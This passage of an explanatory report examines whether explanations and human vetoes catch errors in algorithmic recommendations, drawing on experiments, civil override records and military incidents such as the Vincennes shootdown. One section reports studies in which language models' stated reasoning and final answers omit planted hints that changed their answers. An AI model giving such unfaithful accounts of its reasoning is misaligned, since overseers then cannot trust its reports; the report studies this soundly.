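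They attribute this to attention. A counsellor who sees "college education" listed as a reason for high risk may focus on her disagreement with that reason and decide the case on it, neglecting the person's age or time out of work. They call this causal overattribution. In the warehouse example, an officer might know that the vehicles outside are a common civilian model, reject that reason, and feel that she has dealt with the recommendation. She would not examine the old intelligence record, which contributed three times as many points.

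This finding counts against the hope that explanations will let people apply their own knowledge. In the clinic example, the officer has a good reason to disagree with the software. If disagreeing with one displayed feature makes people worse at using the rest, an officer who is right about the clinic could still make a bad decision elsewhere on the list. But the counsellors' conflicting beliefs were about what causes unemployment in general, whereas the officer knows a specific fact about the case, that the clinic moved to that street. The experiment gives little indication of how well people use such facts.

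The design also limits what these results can show. The researchers assigned explanations to six whole job centres rather than to individual counsellors, so differences in local management or labour markets could be mistaken for an effect of the explanations. Wan and colleagues argue that such differences are highly unlikely to account for their 2022 result. Counsellors also had to look at an older model's rating, so the new model was never their only source of machine advice.

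The outcomes are also an imperfect check on the ratings, because the service refers people to jobs and training. A person whom a counsellor correctly rated as high risk might find work because of that help, and the rating would then look like a mistake.

### Why more agreement can look like better decisions

Laboratory researchers can avoid these problems by using tasks with known answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether product reviews were positive or negative and answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose models about as accurate as the people. Some participants saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that had influenced the answer.

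People with the model's help were more accurate than either people or the model alone, but explanations did not increase their accuracy further. They made participants more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the explanations did not improve the veto.

The choice of equally accurate models mattered because, as Bansal and colleagues pointed out, earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the model alone outperformed both the person and the team. If a person is right 70 per cent of the time and the software 90 per cent, a reassuring explanation with no useful information can raise her accuracy to 90 per cent by persuading her to accept every answer. A study using such a model would report that the explanation had improved her decisions, even though she no longer vetoes anything.

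*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experimental studies from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone is a strict test for a military veto, because current policy does not allow software alone to decide on strikes. Vaccaro and colleagues also measured overall performance, which combines missed and wrongful vetoes, and the studies they reviewed predate today's models. Still, they found that combinations tended to outperform both the person and the AI alone when the person was the better of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI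 was better. An officer's veto should therefore help most with the kinds of building she judges better than the software does, whatever explanation comes with the recommendation.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025 and reached a similar conclusion. Explanations often made a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. Both very technical and very simple explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. That group would include a junior officer new to the software.

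### When checking is cheaper than starting again

Some explanations help people catch errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments, most of them using mazes, with 731 participants in total. In the maze tasks, a simulated AI recommended an exit, sometimes the wrong one. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as a highlighted route to that exit.

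In experiments where people solved mazes with a machine's help, explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers on hard mazes but not on easy ones. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted route runs into a wall is easy. On the easy mazes, people could find the exit themselves with little effort. Explanations that were harder to read helped less, and people relied less on wrong answers when more money depended on getting the maze right.

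Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it, much as the superior does in Aghion and Tirole's model. This also explains the null results, because highlighted words in a review do not prove that the review is positive, so the participant still has to read it and do the task herself. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations have a disappointing record in general because they help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and most do not.

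A maze is the ideal case because a valid route proves that the answer is right, while a broken route shows that the advice is unsound. The explanation therefore gives people a reason to reject only wrong advice, as the test requires. The experiments focused on whether people accepted wrong answers, so they provide stronger evidence that explanations help people reject wrong advice than that they leave right advice accepted. No list of reasons could prove that a building is a militia site the way a valid route proves the answer to a maze.

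Similar past cases may help people judge a recommendation that can't be proved right or wrong. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (Chen et al., 2023) compared feature-based explanations with examples of similar cases and their true outcomes. Feature-based explanations did not improve decisions and made people rely more on wrong predictions. People did better with examples, and person and model together outperformed either alone. If the most similar past cases had turned out differently from the prediction, participants could see a reason for doubt that a list of features would not have shown.

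An army could show an officer the five most similar buildings from earlier in the war and what each turned out to contain, but it often does not know what those buildings contained. If it showed past approvals instead, five earlier strikes that nobody had investigated would look like five confirmed targets.

The closest evidence on explanations written by a language model comes from fact-checking. Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, had 80 people judge whether claims were true. Some read a language model's verdict and explanation, and others read passages retrieved by a search system. Those who read the explanations worked faster than those who read the passages and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Giving people both the passages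 and the explanation was no better than giving them the passages alone.

Newer models make fewer factual errors than the one in that experiment, but there is no obvious reason to expect their remaining errors to be easier to spot. The result suggests that source data help people catch mistakes better than a written rationale does. It also suggests that source data were a sensible thing for *Black Box Warfare* to test, although a rise in approval cannot show whether they worked.

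Source data help most when an explanation directs the officer to the right item. Suppose a full review of a building takes ten minutes and catches 80 per cent of wrong recommendations, while opening the record that contributed most to the score takes one minute and catches half of them. If 480 recommendations arrive in an eight-hour shift and 48 are wrong, the officer could fully review 48 chosen at random and catch about 4 errors, or make the short check on all 480 and catch 24.

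These figures are invented. The short check could catch the warehouse only if the explanation named the record that actually drove the score, and it could never catch the clinic.

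## Tests of whether explanations match the model

An officer with one minute per building needs the explanation to show which record most affected the score. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it shows what determined the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, contrasts this with "what a human would do given the same input". Most people would be suspicious of militia-type vehicles outside a warehouse, so an explanation that listed the vehicles first would sound sensible even if they had little effect on the model's score.

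### Two ways to test an explanation

A tester can remove an input that the explanation lists as important and check whether the score changes by the amount the explanation implies. The warehouse's score of 70 came from 15 points for vehicles, 10 for a phone and 45 for an old intelligence record. Suppose a faulty program's explanation instead gives 40 points for the vehicles, 10 for the phone and 20 for the record. Removing the vehicles would lower the score by 15 points rather than 40, which would show that the explanation is wrong.

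| Input removed | New score | Actual drop | Drop the faulty explanation implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| Phone | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Record | 25 | 45 | 20 |

A measure called infidelity averages the squared gap between the implied and actual drops. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives it as

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

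where $\phi$ holds the explanation's numbers, $I$ is the change to the input $x$, and $s$ is the model's score. For the three removals above, the faulty explanation's infidelity is (25² + 0² + 25²)/3, or about 417. An accurate explanation's would be 0.

The faulty numbers still add up to 70, so they would pass a cruder test that only checks whether the numbers sum to the gap between this building's score and the score of a building with none of the three features. The taxonomy lists both kinds of test as measures of faithfulness and warns that the measures in use are not equivalent. A contractor that says its explanations passed a faithfulness test should have to say which one.

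Removal tests can also mislead. Suppose the system holds two copies of one informer's report, and either copy is enough to put a building on the officer's list. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so the test suggests that the report was irrelevant. With images, a grey patch over the vehicles makes a picture unlike any in the training data, and the score may fall because of the patch rather than because the vehicles are hidden. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to perturbation methods generally, and counts a removal as valid only if the model's training included inputs with parts missing. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removal tests may penalise some explanation methods unfairly, because the methods differ in how much information their removals destroy.

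The other approach is to plant an influence and check whether the explanation includes it. Suppose developers train a test copy of the targeting software to add 50 points to any building filmed by drone 7. A building with the vehicles and the phone scores 25 if another drone filmed it and 75 if drone 7 did. The cut-off is 60, so the building goes on the list only if drone 7 filmed it. An explanation that includes only the vehicles and the phone fails the test.

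Real models pick up such influences by accident. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, a word that described the equipment and not the patient.

### How attribution methods perform

Some early explanations of image models barely depended on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model. The test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the highlighting changes. For a model that computes $3x_1+x_2$, a simple explanation is the pair of weights (3, 1). If random weights turn the model into $-x_1+2x_2$, the explanation should become (−1, 2). According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable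 AI* (2024), two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, gave results that did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. Their maps could still look convincing because people can mistake an outline of the objects in a picture for an explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the earlier criticism of these methods by showing that results depend on the task, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the checks. A separate problem is instability. In 2017, Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed that image changes too small for people to notice could move the highlighting elsewhere without changing the model's label.

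More recent tests use models with known behaviour. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to give one fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They then measured how much of each explanation method's attribution fell on that word.

| Method | How it works | Share on the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | Removes words one at a time | 100% |
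| Shapley value sampling | Averages over sampled orders of adding words | 67% |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model to the results of many altered prompts | 37% |
| KernelSHAP | Fits a linear model designed to estimate Shapley values | 14% |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up the model's sensitivity between a blank prompt and the real one | 4% |

The test was easy for feature ablation, since removing words one at a time will find any single word that decides the model's output. The method would miss the informer's duplicated report, because removing a word from one copy leaves the other intact. In a version of the model that responded to the trigger less reliably, no method attributed more than 8 per cent to the trigger word.

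The gap between the two Shapley methods matters more to a buyer, because a contractor could describe either as showing Shapley values. On a hand-built model in which some features cancel others, KernelSHAP's average squared error was 0.470, compared with 0.055 for sampling. When two features cancelled each other, gradient-based methods gave both a score of zero. If a medical sign on a roof cancelled the points for vehicles outside, such an explanation might show an officer neither, though she would want to know about both. Lee and colleagues also traced one method's poor results to an error in a widely used software library.

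Attribution was better at exposing a model that relied on the wrong part of a picture. For one type of image model, about 95 per cent of the attribution fell on the object when the backgrounds carried no information, but only about half did when the backgrounds helped to predict the answer. A developer could use this drop to discover that a vehicle detector was recognising desert instead of vehicles. For a second type of model, the share was only about 70 per cent even with uninformative backgrounds, so a developer would need to know what share was normal for that type.

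*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) directly changed 116 features inside a language model and compared the effects with SHAP's attributions. The correlation for how much a feature mattered was between 0.25 and 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper found no significant agreement on whether a feature pushed the output up or down. These features were patterns in the model's internal activity, not entries like "phone last night", so the figures may not carry over to a targeting screen. But a list of reasons that got their direction wrong would be a poor guide for a veto, even if it ranked them roughly right.

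### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complicated ones. She argues that a separate explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time misdescribes the other 10 per cent, which would be 48 recommendations in a shift with 480, and the user does not know which ones.

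An explanation model could match every prediction of the original model and still misrepresent how the original made them. Rudin's example is software that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation model could reproduce most of the predictions from race alone. The explanation given to a judge would then be that the software predicted someone's rearrest because they were black, although the software never used race.

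Rudin's argument about missing information bears most directly on the veto. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, does not factor in how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. They could see the omission if they could read the model. Likewise, an officer with a three-line scorecard can see that it leaves out medical use, so her knowledge of the clinic is new information. If she sees only the top six reasons from a larger model, she cannot tell whether the model had no data on the clinic or counted it but gave it little weight.

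Developers usually object that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for structured data, such as tables of ages and dates where each entry is meaningful. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet on data from one Florida county a model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the model helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data. She suggests a possible rule against deploying a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well.

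The strongest reply is that simple scorecards cannot process some of the data that armies collect. The table entry "vehicles outside this week", for example, came from drone video, and radio signals and intercepted messages pose the same problem. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she expects developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one attempt, an image model that shows how separate patches of a picture contribute to its answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* has a similar aim for text. Such designs make it easier to trace how a model uses its input, but a person still could not follow the whole calculation.

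A targeting system could use both approaches. A complex model would label a truck in the video, the officer could check that label against the picture, and a readable scorecard would combine the label with the other evidence. Rudin's argument seems right for the scorecard, but her evidence comes from fields where people eventually learn who was rearrested or which cable failed. An army that rarely learns what was inside a building would struggle to show that its scorecard was as accurate as a black box.

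### The reasons language models give

Researchers can also test a language model's written reasoning by planting an influence on its answer. Suppose they ask a multiple-choice question and the model answers B. They then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account of the reasoning should mention the hint.

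Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so an officer should not take a long explanation to be a more honest one. When further training led models to exploit hints more, their reasoning still mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

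Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found higher rates, from 40 to 90 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent this time. The rise does not show that models had become more open, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient and DeepSeek-R1 may have changed. By a rough keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a person who read only the answer would often miss them. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 and 0 per cent.

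*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested the final answers of eleven frontier models, the part a busy officer would read. Each model answered each question once with a user's suggestion and four times without it. When a model followed the suggestion, the suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the same answer in at most one of the four other runs, and as making no difference if it gave that answer in at least three. Each model had to finish by naming any outside information it had relied on.

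Suppose a language model recommends a strike after reading an informer's tip, and never recommends it in four runs without the tip. If the model's rationale cites only vehicles and a phone, it omits the tip that decided the recommendation. The officer may then mistake the recommendation for independent confirmation of the tip it was based on.

Nine of the eleven models credited between 1 and 31 per cent of the suggestions that influenced them. The other two credited more, including many that made no difference. GPT-5.5 credited 55 per cent of influential suggestions and 23 per cent of those that made no difference, while GPT-5 mini credited 71 and 65 per cent. Averaged equally over the two kinds of suggestion, the best model's accuracy was 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

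Training can make a model's explanations more accurate. Zhou and colleagues trained four smaller models to name a source only when removing it would change the answer, and their scores rose to between 85 and 90 per cent. When a model was trained to mention a source's influence in its reasoning, the score for its final answers stayed at 50 per cent. The questions had short factual answers, and scores were lower when a prompt contained two conflicting sources, as an intelligence file often would. Zhou and colleagues recommend that in high-stakes settings people also rerun the model without each source in turn. For a file of 20 documents with four runs each, that means 80 extra runs per recommendation.

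Unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary questions, without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), for instance, a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified each differently. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not perfectly so. Testers may also have less reasoning to examine in future. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers see less of the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra in visible text.

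### Why prose is harder to check

A tester can check a list of features with numbers. If the list includes "record: 45", the tester can remove the record and see whether the score drops by 45. The language model's rationale for the warehouse was that vehicle movements and a phone were "consistent with the site's established role as a weapons store". It gives no weights, and almost any test result would fit the phrase "consistent with". The old record, which supplied most of the score, appears only as the word "established".

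A tester must therefore decide what a passage claims before testing it, and reasonable methods give different results. Young judged the same texts in two ways. The first method began by searching for phrases such as "professor believes" and counted any match as acknowledging the professor's hint, which gave a rate of 97 per cent. The second used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which gave 54 per cent.

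Fluent writing also hides mistakes. In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, written for the French data-protection regulator, Barot (2024) notes that a language model can include an invented name or fact in an otherwise coherent passage. Barot also cites a medical model that often reached the right diagnosis but misread the images when explaining it. A doctor who spotted the bad reasoning might reject the correct diagnosis, and an officer could veto a correct recommendation for the same reason. Leaving out the reasons would not solve this, because a score without reasons is also hard to contest, as Barot points out.

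### When the data are wrong

An explanation can report the calculation exactly and still support a bad strike if the data is outdated. The warehouse scorecard would pass every test described here, even though a furniture company now owns the building. According to press accounts, outdated target data also led to a 2026 strike in Iran, which a later section covers.

Interpretable models have the same weakness, though simple ones have fewer entries that can be wrong. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries for COMPAS, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. With 130 independent entries, about 73 per cent of forms would contain one, compared with 3 per cent for a model with three entries. But the warehouse scorecard had only three entries, and one of them was six years out of date. The officer would have to compare the record with something outside the calculation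 to discover that, such as a current property register or a recent photograph of the sign over the door.

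## Civil records of how often officials override

No armed force appears to publish how often its officers reject targeting software's recommendations. Some police forces, courts and welfare agencies release override figures for their own software, or have let researchers examine their files. Their staff also have to choose between a machine's assessment and their own, and unlike in most of the experiments above, their decisions affect real people.

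### A score that police can only raise

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, the police fill in a form with 35 risk indicators in a system called VioGén. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", and the level determines the protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). The system made more than 3 million evaluations between 2007 and 2019, and the audit reports that officers kept the software's level in 95 per cent of cases.

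That figure comes from a 2014 study. The interior ministry never gave the auditors its data. Officials also put the acceptance rate at about 95 per cent in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), but it is unclear whether they had made a new count. If the rate held throughout, officers changed about 150,000 of the 3 million evaluations.

Eticas concludes that officers are delegating their judgement to the system. The 95 per cent figure can't establish this, partly because officers cannot lower a level they think is too high and are then recorded as agreeing with it. A 2020 study cited in the audit is better evidence. It found that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload, and there is no obvious reason why the software's advice would have improved at the same time.

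According to The Star, about 8 per cent of women at the lowest risk level and 14 per cent at the next level later reported further harm. Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom the system had assessed. Judges reviewed 98 of these killings, and in 55 the software had put the woman at one of the two lowest levels.

This result is less damning than it looks, because those two levels covered 87 per cent of active cases in 2021 but only 56 per cent of the reviewed deaths. Women at the higher levels were therefore killed much more often relative to their numbers, even though they got more protection, so the score does carry information. Nobody can tell from these totals how many of the 55 an attentive officer would have moved to a higher level, because that depends on what each officer knew at the time.

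The names of the risk levels may also discourage officers from raising a woman's level. When the developers set the cut-offs for an earlier version, one of their criteria was that the number of women at each level should fit the resources available to protect them. A "low risk" rating therefore depended partly on those resources, and an officer who took it purely as a measure of danger would have had less reason to question it.

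### Rules that make overriding difficult

Poland's employment offices began profiling unemployed people in 2014. After a computer-based interview, an algorithm placed each person in one of three categories, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, gives the shares as 2, 65 and 33 per cent. People in the third category had less chance of getting help, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up there, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

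The Polish case is more useful for its rules than for an override rate. HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. The interview question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 preset answers, so a clerk who knew of a different obstacle had to pick the nearest one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the system also deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal, although many complained under administrative law.

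In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Clerks could evidently apply a category without believing in it, so a low override rate under these rules would be weak evidence that they trusted the software. An army that required a general's signature for each veto would also record few vetoes, whether or not its soldiers trusted the recommendations. The human rights commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, arguing that parliament should have specified in law what data the tool could use, and the government later decided to scrap the system.

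### When overriding takes a few words

Kentucky's judges could override recommendations much more easily. They usually set bail by phone in a few minutes, after a court officer has described the case. From March 2011 the officer could also tell them whether the defendant scored low, moderate or high on a particular risk assessment. In June 2011 a law added a recommendation not to require money for release if the score was low or moderate, which it was in 90 per cent of cases. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

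Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 of these decisions (one of her tables has 142,089), building on Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same law. Before the law, judges released about 31 per cent of defendants without money bail. The recommendation raised this share by 15 percentage points among the defendants it covered. Judges therefore still required money or refused release in roughly half of the cases where release without money bail was recommended, an override rate about ten times VioGén's.

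Many defendants could pay bail, so fewer than half stayed in jail. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool.

Decisions changed even though the risk calculation stayed the same. Albright suggests that the recommendation let judges blame the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. This is indirect field evidence for the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, because nobody measured blame. The law also obliged judges to consider the score, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that they had already consulted it in about 81 per cent of cases, and adjusting for the rest lowers the effect near the cut-off from 7.6 to 6.2 percentage points, on a base of 16 per cent. If the same mechanism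 applies to targeting, an officer who sees "strike recommended" next to a score of 87 per cent will approve more strikes than one who sees only the score.

The recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Most of this gap came from differences between judges, as those who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. The gap shrank by three-quarters once Albright allowed each judge a separate response to the law. A single statewide override rate would not show these differences between judges.

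### Whether the judges' overrides helped

To find out whether judges override well, researchers need to know what defendants did after release. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States that used a risk tool from 2016 to early 2020. They defined misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one regardless of skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

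Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them commit misconduct. If only 11 of the 70 with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her overrides made the results worse. She jailed some of those 70, however, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. Because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from defendants whom other judges had released. Without the information from random assignment, the data were compatible with anything from 0 to 98 per cent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

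Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that the overrides of nearly 70 per cent were no better than random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by using information that it lacked. In a survey, these stronger judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

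Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a court administrator could not have told the best judges from the worst from override rates alone. The officer who knows about the clinic resembles the best judges because she has a relevant fact that the software lacks. But the same freedom to override would let a colleague veto a sound strike, or approve a bad one, because of something that happened in another town yesterday.

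### A fault in Allegheny County

The most encouraging civil record comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it also marks the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

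For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so staff unknowingly saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from correct data and compared them with the scores staff saw. Their sample was 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017, some from before the tool's introduction.

Staff turned down 34 per cent of the referrals that the tool marked as mandatory, and 43 per cent of those it marked only because its data were wrong. The 34 per cent includes these mistaken flags, so the rate for correct flags must have been lower. Staff therefore rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. The veto was still far from complete protection, because 57 per cent of mistaken flags led to an investigation.

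Staff did better when the score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half of the underscored families investigated in this range went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Staff could avoid errors of omission only because they could open investigations that the tool had not recommended.

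De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the result partly to staff knowing what the caller had said and being able to open the county's records, which still contained the correct family history. Staff had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, and new staff who have always had a score might do worse. Barot's point that a bare score is hard to contest applied less here, because staff could assess the family directly. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether reasons would have helped. Showing the inputs might have exposed the zeros, or it might have persuaded staff that they no longer needed to open the records.

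The Allegheny finding is compatible with the finding about the judges because the two studies tested different skills. In Allegheny, a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct data, so the study tested whether staff noticed faulty inputs. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges could predict behaviour better than a working algorithm. People seem to be better at noticing faulty inputs, at least when they can look up the facts. The old record in the warehouse example is a faulty input. Judging whether the men inside a building will launch an attack next week requires a forecast, and the evidence from the judges gives less reason to trust a person over a good model for that.

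### Reading an override rate

A low override rate can mean that the advice is good or that the reviewer is passive. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and let $w$ and $r$ be the shares of wrong and right recommendations that the reviewer rejects, as before. If she can only accept or reject, the override rate is

$$o=e\,w+(1-e)\,r$$

Suppose the published override rate is 5 per cent. The software might be wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the reviewer might reject 81 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 1 per cent of the right ones. Or the software might be wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the reviewer might reject 5 per cent of all recommendations, right or wrong. If an agency publishes only the override rate, $o$, readers can't tell how often the software is wrong, or what share of wrong and right recommendations the reviewer rejects.

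To estimate reviewers' errors, an agency could have independent investigators rework a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer or the reviewer's. The sample has to include accepted recommendations, since a file of overrides doesn't contain missed vetoes. The agency could also hide the software's answer in some cases until the reviewer has written down her own decision. If she agrees with the software 95 per cent of the time before seeing its answer, she is reaching the same conclusions independently. But if her agreement rises from 70 per cent before seeing the answer to 95 per cent after, the software is changing many of her decisions, and the reworked cases would show whether for better or worse. Checking computer logs is cheaper but can only reveal the worst reviews, such as 300 approvals by someone who opened no source documents.

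High override rates are just as ambiguous. Kentucky's recommendation applied to scores of up to 13, but Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The judges may therefore have overridden many recommendations because they disagreed with the legislature about how lenient to be, not because they doubted the score. Similarly, an officer who vetoes half of all recommended strikes might think that the software identifies buildings well but that her commander accepts too many civilian deaths.

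### What changes in war

The civil systems give people more chances to correct a mistake. Spanish police reassess a woman at extreme risk within 72 hours and one at low risk every 60 days, so a later officer can raise a level that an earlier one left too low. A child whose case the hotline turns down may be reported again in another call. Civil officials do not always have more time for the original decision, since a Kentucky bail decision may take only a three-minute phone call, but bail decisions do not cause physical destruction.

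Allegheny's staff also had records that the fault had not affected. A targeting officer may have access only to documents that come from the same feeds as the recommendation, and she cannot call the people in the building to ask what they do there. Those people cannot object either. Unemployed Poles had no proper right of appeal, but they knew that an office had assessed them, and a commissioner could take the matter to court.

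Outcomes are the hardest part of the civil studies to reproduce for military strikes. A court eventually learns whether a released defendant returned to court, but never what a jailed one would have done. For strikes, evidence is mostly missing when the recommendation was approved, because the strike often destroys it. An army could borrow part of Angelova and colleagues' method by assigning recommendations to officers at random, but it would still need to find out what had been inside a fair number of the buildings.

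## What accidents and wars show

Armies sometimes learn what they hit, usually after killing people they did not mean to kill. The best inquiries compare what the software displayed with what the crew believed. Several of these inquiries concern air defence, where a wrong decision leaves wreckage and sometimes recorded radar data.

### Air defence in 1988 and 2003

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air passenger jet took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the jet. About seven minutes after take-off, the crew shot it down with two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

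Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US investigation, had the system's recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members in the ship's combat centre reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from a different aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a smaller display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Later analysts have suggested that the airliner's track number was reassigned to a US aircraft that was descending. If so, when the captain asked about the airliner, he may have received accurate information about the US aircraft instead.

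Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing that the jet might be a threat to deciding to fire. The missiles needed his authorisation, so he could have prevented the launch by withholding it. But a veto over the software would not have helped, because the software had not recommended firing. His crew had reported a threat that the data did not support. Captain David Carlson of the frigate *Sides*, which was nearby and also tracking the jet, judged that it was no danger.

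Rogers also had reason to fear the consequences of holding fire. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors, and the Navy had removed the ship's captain from command. McLaughlin and Spiess's model would predict more firing after such an example, though nobody can say how much the *Stark* case influenced Rogers.

The crew of the *Vincennes* expected an attack and misread data from the ship's Aegis system to fit that expectation. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of bias against automation, but it does not look much like the algorithm aversion found in experiments, because the crew do not seem to have distrusted Aegis.

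On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait acted on a false classification by their system and shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. According to the British board of inquiry, the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The software had classified the jet by its flight path, using very broad criteria, and the jet had not answered the electronic signal that asks aircraft to identify themselves. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

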